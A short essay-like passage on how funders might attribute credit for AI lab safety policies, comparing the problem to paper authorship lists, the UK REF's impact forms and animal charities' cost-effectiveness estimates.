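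Lab policies also have no list of authors. A paper's authors usually agree on whose names to include before they publish, and although the resulting list is far from a perfect record, it gives evaluators a starting point. A lab could publish a similar list with its safety policy. The REF's new form has an optional space for naming people who helped create an impact, such as technical staff and outside partners. They must agree to be named, and the panels don't see the list, so a university can thank people generously without affecting its grade. A lab might likewise be more willing to name outside advisers if no funder used the list to divide credit.

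An agreed measure of the result is the hardest thing to supply. Public lenders count dollars, and bibliometricians count papers or citations. Animal charities can at least count hens, though they disagree about what to do with that number. The Humane League reports only the number of hens spared, Šimčikas multiplies it by years, and Animal Charity Evaluators converts the result into days of intense suffering avoided. It estimates that The Humane League's cage-free work avoids 88 such days per dollar, with a range from 17 to 351.

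Nobody has a comparable unit for lab policies. A funder could begin with records that are easier to get by asking applicants, for each policy they list, what they spent, who else worked on the policy and who paid those others. It could then compare the answers across applicants.
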